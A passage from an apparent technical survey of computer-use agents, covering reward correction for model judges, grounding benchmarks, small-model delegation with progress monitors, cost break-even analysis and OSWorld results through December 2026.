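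UI-Mate therefore adds two more tests of the checker. It must reject a correct result that has been altered to be plausible but wrong, such as a spreadsheet in which a single subscription still has the old address, and it must accept a result constructed to be different but legitimate. CUA-Lite's checks are less certain because Zhou and colleagues didn't fully audit them and a model judges some of the tasks.

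Many desktop tasks have no program that can check whether they were completed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to judge this from only the instruction and the final screenshot. They estimated the judge's error rate on a separate set of labelled tasks and adjusted its verdicts accordingly.

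Let $r^*$ be the true result and $\tilde{r}$ the judge's verdict, each either 0 or 1. Let $e_+$ be the share of real successes that the judge rejects, and $e_-$ the share of failures that it accepts. The average verdict is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = e_- + (1 - e_+ - e_-)\, r^*$$

Solving for $r^*$ gives the corrected reward:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

Suppose the judge rejects 20% of successes and accepts 10% of failures. An acceptance then gives a reward of $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.29$, and a rejection gives $-0.1/0.7 \approx -0.14$. Real successes average a reward of $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 \approx 1$, and real failures average $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 \approx 0$.

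The rewards are now right on average, but the correction can't identify which verdicts are wrong. The judge could still pass a letter that looks finished but hasn't been saved, and the model would then receive a reward of 1.29 instead of 1. The error rates may also change as the model learns and reaches new kinds of screen.

Sumyk and Kosovan compared corrected rewards with uncorrected ones, and one shared model with a separate model for each operating system. All the models started from UI-TARS.

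| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Shared model, uncorrected rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Shared model, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate models, uncorrected rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate models, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Every trained model beat the original, even those trained with the uncorrected judge. With separate models, the correction added 5.1 points on average. The reason it helped is less clear. Within a single operating system, the correction shifts and stretches all the rewards in the same way, so it never changes which attempts score higher. In the standard GRPO formula, it would cancel out. Sumyk and Kosovan used a related method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), in which the size of the rewards can affect training. They report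 no repeated runs, so the benefit needs confirmation before other developers rely on it.

### One model or one per operating system

Separate models did better than the shared model in five of the six matched comparisons in that table. With corrected rewards, they led by 5.9 points on macOS, 3.9 on Windows and 3.3 on Linux. The shared model led only on Windows with uncorrected rewards, by 2.6 points. This is reasonable evidence for separate training from that starting model. The experiment didn't include UI-TARS-2's compromise of training specialists and then averaging their parameters.

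Larger projects still train one model for several operating systems. UI-Mate's largest version, with 27 billion parameters, scored 66.2% on Windows Agent Arena and 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which shows that a shared model can work well on both systems. These scores don't refute the smaller experiment, because they may be due to a different starting model and far more data.

### Training on whole jobs

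UI-Mate and CUA-Master are two of the latest models to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. UI-Mate uses a tree of what users can do in each program to generate more tasks for the parts that have little training data. Otherwise, short tasks in a single program accumulate because they are the easiest to produce.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Master*, look for new tasks outside their own system:

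1. They collect tutorial videos for more than 650 programs from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili.
2. An annotator model divides the videos into tasks. To reconstruct the actions, the system looks for moments when words such as "click" or "drag" coincide with a change on the screen.
3. The annotator breaks these tasks into small operations and combines compatible ones into new tasks with automatic checks. The developers can set the number of operations and programs in each task.
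4. An agent attempts the new tasks. After a failure, the system restores the last good snapshot of the machine and tells the agent what went wrong, but not how to solve it.

Restoring snapshots made recordings of hard tasks much easier to obtain. For tasks with 40 operations in three programs, 49.8% of attempts eventually succeeded with snapshots, compared with 14.6% when the agent had the same number of retries but had to start over each time.

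Yu and colleagues ran three rounds of imitation learning, adding 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. After each round, they chose the next tasks based on the model's weaknesses. In every round, they retrained the original model on all the data collected so far. They then used reinforcement learning on about 12,000 tasks, which raised the model's score on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0 by roughly 15 points.

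Their tests place both projects and their starting models under similar conditions:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Windows Agent Arena | macOSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61.4% | 8.9% | 47.4% | 40.7% |
| UI-Mate-27B, trained from it | 77.6% | 24.0% | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.6% | 0.8% | 40.7% | 30.4% |
| CUA-Master-27B, trained from it | 80.2% | 36.9% | 56.2% | 43.0% |

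UI-Mate's own report shows a gain of 24.5 points on OSWorld-Verified over its starting model, Qwen3.6-27B, while tests by Yu and colleagues show a gain of 16.2 points. The two reports nearly agree on UI-Mate's final score, so most of the difference comes from the starting model's score, which UI-Mate's report puts at 52.5%.

In the table, UI-Mate gained about 16 points on both OSWorld-Verified and Windows Agent Arena but lost 3.6 on macOSWorld, which suggests narrow learning. CUA-Master improved on all four benchmarks. A single comparison can't establish the cause of UI-Mate's drop, but developers should test specialised models outside the systems they mainly trained on.

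### Dependence on a stronger teacher

Small models often depend on a stronger model to improve. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on GPT-5.5's desktop recordings, it scored 44.8%, compared with 35.4% when they used Qwen3.5-27B's recordings. Without the written reasoning, the gap was only 2.7 points, so most of GPT-5.5's advantage as a teacher came from the reasoning it wrote out.

CUA-Master also found that stronger annotator models produced larger gains in every round, while a model that annotated its own training data improved much less. This may limit what a developer can achieve without access to a leading model. If the teacher never succeeds at a kind of task, filtering for success also removes that kind of task from the training data.

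With reinforcement learning, the model can find solutions that no recording contains, which reduces this dependence but doesn't always remove it. CUA-Lite's web training used GPT-4.1 to classify attempts as successes or failures, so GPT-4.1's errors could still affect the result.

After training, UI-Mate can also use a recording of a teacher's work as guidance for the current task. To discourage blind copying, its developers left steps out of the training demonstrations and included some that didn't match the screen. On 33 office tasks, one demonstration raised the rate of full success from 17.2% to 35.4%, but the demonstrations came from a stronger agent that had already completed the same tasks. The benchmark also includes 45 human demonstrations of related but different tasks, for which the report gives no overall results.

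## When is a task-specific model worth calling?

Finding a button on a screenshot used to be the standard reason to call a task-specific model. The best general models of late 2026 find buttons better than task-specific models do, so agents built on them rarely need that help. A small task-specific model is still worth calling if it can take over whole steps of the work, if the agent has to run on the user's own machine, or if general models do the job badly.

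### How general models overtook the specialists

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models find 1,581 small targets in high-resolution screenshots of professional software. The test covers 23 programs, such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, and three operating systems, according to the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard*.

At first, general models could barely do this. Shi and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.8%. Training for grounding made a large difference. In *MHVF*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured the small general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 23.6% and UI-Venus-Ground-7B, a grounding model with the same architecture, at 50.3%. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a 72-billion-parameter version at 61.9%.

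Part of the specialists' lead came from the general models' trouble with tiny targets. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B propose several locations, zoom in on each and check its answers. Without more training, its score rose to 53.6%, above the specialist's score without the search. But this search can take up to 29 model outputs per screenshot. The specialist's training was also still useful, since the specialist reached 66.6% with the same search.

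General models then improved faster. Shi and colleagues list Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 72.7%. The next table gives scores from the second half of 2026, as reported in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| System | Type | Without zooming | With zooming or cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
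| UI-Venus-2-27B | Specialist | 74.1% | not given |
| Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | Specialist | 76.6% | 81.5% |
| Indeed-UI-32B | Specialist | 73.7% | 82.7% |
| GroundCascade | Two specialists together | not applicable | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 76.9% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens | General | not given | 87.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General | 87.3% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 92.7% | not given |

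GroundCascade has the highest score among the specialists, but it averages 2.56 model calls per target and still misses twice as many targets as Astra. *GroundingPI* (2026), which describes a competing specialist, reports a score of 93.17% for Astra, so OpenAI isn't the only source for Astra's high score.

Small general models have improved too. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.2% before their grounding training, more than the 72-billion-parameter specialist of 2025. Their training raised the score to only 65.7%.

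ScreenSpot-Pro has been public since 2025, so models may have seen some of it in training. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer test with 1,500 tasks on generated screens. It compares general models with 39 configurations of specialist systems.

| Tasks | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best specialist configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 97.6% | 97.8% | 68.4% |
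| Positions and regions in text | 69.6% | 53.4% | 34.0% |
| 100 professional programs | 82.4% | 82.0% | 75.4% |
| Average | 83.2% | 77.7% | 59.3% |

The text score is partly unfair to the specialist because 134 of the 500 text tasks required a box, and this specialist can only return a point, so it scored zero on all of them. On the other 366 tasks, the specialist's score works out to about 46% and Fable 5's to about 75%. The gap in professional programs is only seven points, so a specialist is a much closer substitute for Fable 5 on ordinary buttons than on spreadsheet borders or single letters.

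A general model can also look bad at pointing because of a fault in the harness. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% on PointerBench because it gave most coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead of in pixels. After Sacco and colleagues converted the coordinates, it scored 78.1%. A developer should check for this kind of mismatch before adding a grounding model.

### Why delegating a click saves so little

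A general model has already read the screenshot by the time it decides to click Save. To delegate the click to a grounding model, it has to describe the button, which takes about as many tokens as giving the coordinates. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, 20 tokens cost a tenth of a cent either way. Delegating adds the cost of the grounding model's call, and the description may lose information.

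This calculation leaves out any reasoning the general model does before it points. Sacco and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 77.7% with reasoning and 67.5% without. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 72.7% to 51.6%, which is below the best specialist's score. A grounding model may therefore still help a planner that has to answer quickly.

A task-specific model may also help a weaker planner, as small specialists helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Agent S2. The fixed-planner test by Gurbuz and colleagues doesn't measure how much such a model helps, because the planner never got to choose where to point on the screen itself.

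### Jobs that still favour a small model

Small models can run on the user's own hardware. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-UI-Agent scores 67.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, or 74.0% with zooming. That is far below Astra but about level with Gemini 3 Pro. Another version scores 76.1% without zooming. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, which reduces the computation.

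Running the grounding model locally doesn't keep the screen private if a planner in the cloud receives the same screenshots. If a tenancy agreement must stay on the user's computer, the planner has to run there too. That rules out Astra, and a good local grounding model may be the best help available.

General models are also weaker at some other locating tasks. In *GroundAnything*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find objects, text, document regions and interface elements. It averaged 72.42% across 30 tests, compared with 71.35% for Astra. Results on individual tasks can differ much more than these averages. In the *GroundingPI* report, the specialist model scored 74.82% at outlining the parts of document pages, compared with 60.59% for Astra, but only 65.78% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where Astra scored 93.17%. An agent therefore has a good reason to call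 such a model to mark every heading, table and figure in a thousand scanned contracts, but not to click Save.

Faster output also helps most with this kind of job, because most models write coordinates one token at a time and a page with hundreds of boxes takes a long time. Yu and colleagues also trained a version that predicts blocks of tokens in parallel. It is more than twice as fast, but its average falls to 61.75%. Another mode, which drafts tokens in parallel and then checks them, was 4.51 times as fast as the ordinary version on a standard object-detection test and lost only 0.74 points. A click needs only two numbers, so neither method saves much time there.

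An ordinary program is sometimes a better helper than a task-specific model. In PointerBench, no leading general model placed the text cursor correctly more than half the time when the position was immediately before, after or between words. The task-specific models were correct less than 24% of the time, so calling one would lower accuracy. Text recognition, as in Agent S2, or the accessibility layer can supply the position more directly.

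### Giving a small model the routine steps

Delegation saves more when the general model doesn't have to read the screen at all. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, let a small model run the agent by default and call a large one only at certain moments. Two monitors, both small text classifiers, read the agent's recent reasoning and actions after every step:

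1. The stuck monitor looks for repeated actions and lack of progress. If its score passes a threshold, the large model chooses the next action.
2. The milestone monitor also reads the user's task and looks for a completed stage, such as finding the right file. When it detects one, a large model receives the steps since the last checkpoint and screenshots from both points. It checks whether the agent has made progress and whether the screen matches what the user wanted. If either check fails, the large model takes over.

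The two monitors catch different failures. When the small model EvoCUA-8B failed a task, it took 2.8 times as many steps on average as when it succeeded, often because it was stuck in a loop. In other failures, it worked smoothly towards the wrong result and then marked the task as finished. Wei and colleagues found that using both monitors worked better than either alone.

| Agent | Benchmark | Success | Cost per task | Steps by the large model |
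|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B alone | OSWorld | 43.3% | $0.022 | none |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | OSWorld | 60.1% | $0.132 | all |
| EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 | OSWorld | 58.2% | $0.051 | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Kimi K2.5 | OSWorld | 59.3% | $0.078 | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | OSWorld | 58.1% | $0.881 | all |
| EvoCUA-8B with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld | 55.4% | $0.224 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | WebArena | 60.1% | $0.335 | all |
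| AgentTrek-32B with GPT-5.2 | WebArena | 58.8% | $0.208 | 56.3% |

With EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5, the cost fell by 61% and the average response time fell from 8.3 to 4.5 seconds. The large model took no steps in just over half of the tasks. The largest saving was 75%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The choice of small model to pair with Kimi K2.5 affected the cost more than the success rate. EvoCUA-8B, which is trained to operate computers, scores 12.5 points higher than the general model Qwen3-VL-8B when each works alone. When paired with Kimi K2.5, EvoCUA-8B did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL-8B but cost a third less, because Kimi K2.5 had to step in less often.

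Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what a failure costs. EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 saves 8.1 cents per task but succeeds 1.9 percentage points less often than Kimi K2.5 alone. If that difference is real, the saving is worthwhile only when an extra failed task costs less than about $4.26. For the pair with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the limit is about $24. The $4.26 limit is very uncertain because the 1.9-point difference amounts to only about seven tasks. The savings also depend on the large models' prices, and all the large models in the experiment are out of date.

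The monitors track progress but not what is at stake in the next action, a weakness that average success rates don't show. The milestone check also runs after the small model has acted, so it can detect an email sent to the wrong person but can't prevent it. The milestone monitor finds only 65% of the milestones that a larger model had labelled, while the other monitor finds 92% of stuck moments. Even so, its timing was better than checking every few steps, which gave success rates of 55.1% on OSWorld at about $0.07 per task and 52.5% on WebArena at $0.24.

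### How difficult a job can a small model take?

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested this with 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty, comparing GPT-5 with 16 open models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. The models worked without any screen input, using eight simple tools for actions such as looking up a record or checking a constraint. The table compares GPT-5 with Gemma 4 26B, the best open model overall. Its last column gives the smallest open model whose confidence interval for success rate was entirely above 70%.

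| Job | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Smallest model reliably above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions without tools | 100% | 80.0% | 0.6 billion parameters |
| Make one tool call | 100% | 97.8% | 3 billion |
| Use one tool's result in a second call | 73.3% | 82.2% | 2 billion |
| Choose the next step from a result | 53.3% | 51.1% | none |
| Combine sources that conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% | none |
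| Plan many steps under lasting constraints | 0% | 10.2% | none |
| All tasks | 60.0% | 59.6% | |

The most useful result here is that, for single tool calls, a model that fits on an ordinary laptop can make a well-defined lookup about as reliably as GPT-5. The 20-point lead on the first row means less, because all nine of GPT-5's failures there came from one task, in which it paraphrased a passage and the automatic scorer didn't recognise the wording. On the three middle levels, the samples are too small to establish that the two models are equal.

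On a Mac, Gemma 4 26B cost $0.0022 per successful task and took 16 seconds, while GPT-5 cost $0.0327 and took 41 seconds. The Mac price assumes a rate of 50 cents per hour and counts only the seconds in use, so a machine that is idle most of the day costs more per task. Gemma was about 15 times cheaper than GPT-5 on the Mac, but only about three times cheaper on a rented graphics processor.

Size was a poor guide to ability. Ministral 3 with 8 billion parameters made 84% of single tool calls correctly, while the version with 14 billion made 24% correctly. On one planning task, the 8-billion version worked out an answer but never submitted it. Adding one sentence that told it to call the submission tool raised its success from none of five attempts to all five. The same sentence had no effect on the four other models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tried it on. A developer therefore has to test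 the specific model on the specific job.

AgentFloor tested GPT-5, which is now an old model, so its results can't show how today's best models would do on the hardest level. The results are better evidence about the easy levels, where a newer general model has little room to improve on a score of 98%. The small models it tested are also general, and a model fine-tuned for a particular lookup might do better than they did.

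### Working out the break-even point

Suppose a cheap model attempts a step at cost $c$, and a check of its answer costs $k$. If the check accepts the answer, the harness uses it. If not, the general model does the step at cost $C$. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that the check accepts, $f$ the share of all attempts that it accepts wrongly, and $L$ the average loss from each wrong acceptance. The average cost of a step is then

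$$c + k + (1-q)C + fL$$

Using the general model every time costs $C$. Delegation is cheaper when

$$qC > c + k + fL$$

With $C$ = 10 cents and $c = k$ = 1 cent, the required acceptance rate depends heavily on the cost of mistakes:

| Wrongly accepted ($f$) | Loss from each ($L$) | Delegation pays if $q$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any amount | 20% |
| 1% | $0.50 | 25% |
| 1% | $5 | 70% |
| 1% | $10 | impossible |

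If each wrong acceptance loses $5, the 1% of steps that are wrongly accepted add an average of 5 cents per step, more than twice the cost of the cheap model and the check together. Falling prices for general models also weaken the case for calling a task-specific model. If $C$ fell to 2 cents and the other costs stayed the same, even a cheap model that made no mistakes would save nothing.

GroundCascade provides realistic values for $q$ and $f$. Its first model locates the target on the full screenshot, then again on a close-up around that point. If the two answers differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, the system accepts the second. Otherwise it passes the step to another model. On ScreenSpot-Pro this test accepted 75.3% of the answers, and 9.8% of those were wrong, so $f$ is about 7.4%. Of the answers it rejected, 40.3% were wrong. The test is therefore good at finding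 doubtful answers but still lets many mistakes through. If the general model did the rejected steps at 10 cents each, with the other costs as above, delegation would save money only if a wrong click cost less than about 75 cents.

The formula somewhat overstates the losses from using the cheap model because it assumes the general model is perfect. Astra misses 7.3% of the same targets, so only the cheap model's extra losses should count. The formula understates the losses when the check comes after the action, as in Wei and colleagues' system, because a rejected step may already have done damage.

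The loss varies more than anything else in the formula, so the harness should choose a model partly by how much harm a mistake would do. A small model is suitable for copying 40 subscription prices into a spreadsheet, because a script can compare every cell with the source before the agent saves the file. It is also suitable for opening menus and scrolling through lists, where a mistake usually wastes a step or two. It is a poor choice for making a payment or emailing a landlord, even if the click itself is easy, because the few cents saved don't justify the risk.

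Delegation also has a fixed cost, since someone has to choose the small model, train the monitors and test them again after each update. At a saving of 8.1 cents per task, as with EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5, it takes about 12,300 tasks to recover every $1,000 spent on that work. A company that processes thousands of similar forms a week can reach that number quickly, but someone who needs a few addresses changed after moving house is better off using the general model for the whole job.

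## How much computer work can agents finish, and at what cost?

The best agents now score about 90% on short computer tasks. Each task usually takes them a minute or two and costs less than a dollar. On jobs that take a person an hour or more, they meet roughly 70% of the requirements but fully complete only a third to half of the jobs, and each attempt costs several dollars or more.

### How OSWorld tests an agent

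Each task in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark by Xie and colleagues, combines a saved machine state, an instruction and a script that inspects the result. If the task were to replace the old address in a spreadsheet of subscriptions, the test would run as follows:

1. A configuration file prepares a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the harness can reset between tasks. It copies the spreadsheet to the disk and opens it in Calc.
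2. The agent receives the instruction and works until it stops or runs out of steps.
3. The harness retrieves what the check needs, in this case the saved file.
4. An evaluation function compares the file with the required result and returns a score.

Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions for 369 tasks. The functions check the result, so the agent can complete a task with a menu, a keyboard shortcut or a search-and-replace box.

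| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at release | 12.2% |
| April 2024 | People | 72.4% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

The 2026 scores are for OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, announced this revision in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The two August scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results. Claude Fable 5 worked only through the screen and had one run of up to 100 steps per task. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads the full ranking, which isn't limited to models working that way.

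For the revision, the OSWorld team repaired tasks that users had reported as faulty and retested models under uniform settings. It also moved the tests to cloud machines, which cut a full run to less than an hour. Eight tasks that use Google Drive can still fail because of network changes, so developers may leave them out and report results on 361 tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies with models on the leaderboard gave feedback or helped with the repairs. They had seen many of the faults but also had an interest in the outcome.

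The human score of 72.4% predates these repairs. Some of the tasks people failed may have been faulty, so a model that scores higher isn't necessarily better than a person at the repaired tasks. The tasks are also short, taking a person a median of about two minutes.

### Longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0

By early 2026, the best systems had passed 80% on the original benchmark, so its scores could no longer separate them well. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) therefore introduced 108 much longer tasks.

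| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a person | about 2 minutes | about 1.6 hours |
| Steps by a leading agent | about 30 | more than 250 |
| Programs and web services per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Scoring | usually pass or fail | 27.25 checkpoints per task on average |

In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old company portal by following a PDF guide. It must find the right amount on a receipt that shows several, match emails to bank charges, and look up an employee number in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

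Yuan and colleagues make such jobs repeatable by running their own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. The harness can therefore set the starting data, send messages during the task and inspect the final state. A language model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts.

One small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and using the software themselves. Interviews with people who do the work produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a report of a talk by Yuan, adds that the benchmark doesn't cover the specialist software used in medicine, law and finance. Some skills also get little testing, since only ten tasks change while the agent works and only six require it to ask the user something.

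### Partial scores and finished jobs

OSWorld 2.0 reports two results. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the agent passes checkpoint $j$ of task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_{ij}$ be the checkpoint's weight, with the weights in each task adding up to 1. For $N$ tasks,

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j w_{ij}c_{ij}, \qquad \text{binary completion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_j c_{ij}$$

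The product is 1 only if every checkpoint passes. Suppose two agents each attempt three jobs with ten equally weighted checkpoints:

| Job | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the landlord | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct the subscriptions | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Book a removal van | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| **Partial score** | 90% | 60% |
| **Binary completion** | 0% | 33% |

Agent A has the higher partial score but hasn't finished anything. It may still be more useful to someone who can quickly find and correct the three mistakes. Agent B is more useful to someone who needs at least one job done without further work.

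The two measures can also diverge in real results. On Snorkel AI's public *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, one entry for Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort has a binary completion of 36.89% and a partial score of 68.92%. An entry at the next higher setting has a lower binary completion, 33.33%, but a higher partial score, 73.11%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, charts only binary completion.

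A task with many requirements is hard to complete fully. An agent that met each of 27 independent requirements 97% of the time would meet all of them only 44% of the time. Requirements in real tasks aren't independent, since one misread receipt can make several entries wrong.

A partial score can also overstate how useful the work is. The grader checks only the final state and scores the checkpoints separately. An expense claim with the right name, account code and attachments could therefore earn most of the credit even if the amount is wrong. Yuan and colleagues reduce this problem by giving important checkpoints more weight.

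### Results from June to December 2026

In the first results, from June 2026, agents could take up to 500 steps per task. The last column shows the average cost per attempt divided by the share of tasks completed.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
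| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

MiniMax M3's cost in the last column is low, but it completed only five tasks, and paying for more attempts might not have completed others. Claude Opus 4.8 produced six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5, for a gain of only about five points in partial score but nearly eight in binary completion.

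Success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer ones.

The step limit can also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether the limit was 150 or 500 steps, because it used only 95 on average. Claude Opus 4.7, when limited to one action per step, completed 4.6% with a limit of 150 steps and 13.9% with a limit of 500.

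By December, the best published results were much higher, but they are hard to compare. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at every effort level, with different scores and no explanation. Other sources give further results for the same model:

| Source of the Claude Opus 5 result | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI, higher entry at maximum effort | 44.33% | 77.67% |
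| Snorkel AI, lower entry at maximum effort | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| Anthropic's average of five runs, as listed by Steel.dev | not given | 70.6% |
| OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, offline subset | not given | 70.2% |

The two Snorkel AI entries differ by about 14 completed tasks. Both are well above June's 20.6%, so the progress is real, but the gap between them is too large to rank the leading models with confidence.

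Steel.dev's *osworld 2*, an independent list of published results, identifies several reasons why scores may not match:

- **Releases.** The August release of the benchmark changed tasks and grading from the June release.
- **Subsets.** Google and OpenAI report results on a subset that works without internet access. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% comes from that subset, as does the 69.2% that Google reports for Gemini 4 Argon, the best of three runs.
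- **Grading.** Anthropic's run of Claude Fable 5.1 reached a partial score of 77.9% and completed 41.7% of tasks, but it used modified tasks and grading.

Safeguards can lower a score too. According to Snorkel AI's report of the talk, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 scored zero on some tasks because a safeguard was triggered, so those zeros don't show that the models couldn't do the work.

In early December 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no OSWorld 2.0 entry for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model. The company did list GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a test of long professional jobs. Yuan and colleagues report that graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of that test's public tasks, so the scores measure more than the ability to operate a desktop. OpenAI earlier reported 59.3% for the older GPT-6 Astra under the same test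 name, but the versions or settings probably differ, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score isn't evidence that it is worse.

### Measuring speed fairly

Agents used to be very slow, even on short tasks. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that agents could take tens of minutes to do work that takes people a few minutes.

A slow virtual machine can make a fast model look slow, so *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran every agent on identical cloud machines. Each agent received screenshots as input and acted with a mouse and keyboard. The measured time runs from when the agent receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, and excludes preparing the machine and checking the result.

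To save time and money, Aggarwal and colleagues also reduced each benchmark to a smaller set of tasks. They described every task by a list of how the tested agents had done on it, including both partial scores and full completions. Two tasks are close when the same agents did well or badly on both. From each benchmark $B$, the team looked for a subset $S$ of $K$ tasks that makes the following quantity small:

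$$\mathcal{E}(S)=\frac{2\,d(S,B)-d(S,S)-d(B,B)}{m}$$

Here $d(X,Y)$ is the average distance between a task in $X$ and a task in $Y$. The first term favours tasks that resemble the benchmark as a whole, and the second favours variety within the subset. The third is the same for every subset, and $m$, the average distance between different tasks, only sets the scale.

They chose the smallest subset size $K$ that gave a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full set's ranking of agents. For this test, they predicted each agent's results from a subset chosen without that agent's data. They kept 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks, which cut testing time by 84.9%. For OSWorld 2.0, they kept 52 of 63 tasks, so their results cover less than half of the benchmark's 108 tasks.

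| Agent and reasoning effort | Benchmark | Score | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | OSWorld | 87.6% | 86 seconds | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | OSWorld | 90.8% | 90 seconds | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | OSWorld | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | OSWorld | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | OSWorld | 61.8% | not given | $0.01 |
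| GPT-6 Astra, high | OSWorld 2.0 | 75.0% | 15 minutes | $7.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | OSWorld 2.0 | 76.9% | 21 minutes | not given |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | OSWorld 2.0 | 59.9% | not given | $2.91 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | OSWorld 2.0 | 34.0% | not given | $0.39 |

All the scores include partial credit. GPT-6 Astra's result at low effort was stable over five runs, with its score varying by about 1.8 points and its time by about two seconds.

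A more expensive model may bring no benefit on short tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's best score in the same time for less than a sixth of the price. On the longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra led by about 15 points. Open-weight models were slower or weaker. Kimi K3, for example, matched GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld but took 4.4 times as long.

GPT-6 Astra's times on OSWorld 2.0 are much shorter than the 40 minutes per task that OpenAI reports. OpenAI's figure comes from simulated response times on a different selection of tasks. In the same simulation, the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task, nearly twice as long.

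### When more reasoning saves time

A model can produce more or fewer tokens of reasoning before each action. More reasoning would seem to make an agent slower, but Aggarwal and colleagues found the opposite for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on OSWorld:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Time per task | Steps | Output tokens | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.6% | 492 seconds | 56.0 | 1,598 | 8.8 |
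| Medium | 57.6% | 268 seconds | 32.5 | 4,125 | 8.2 |

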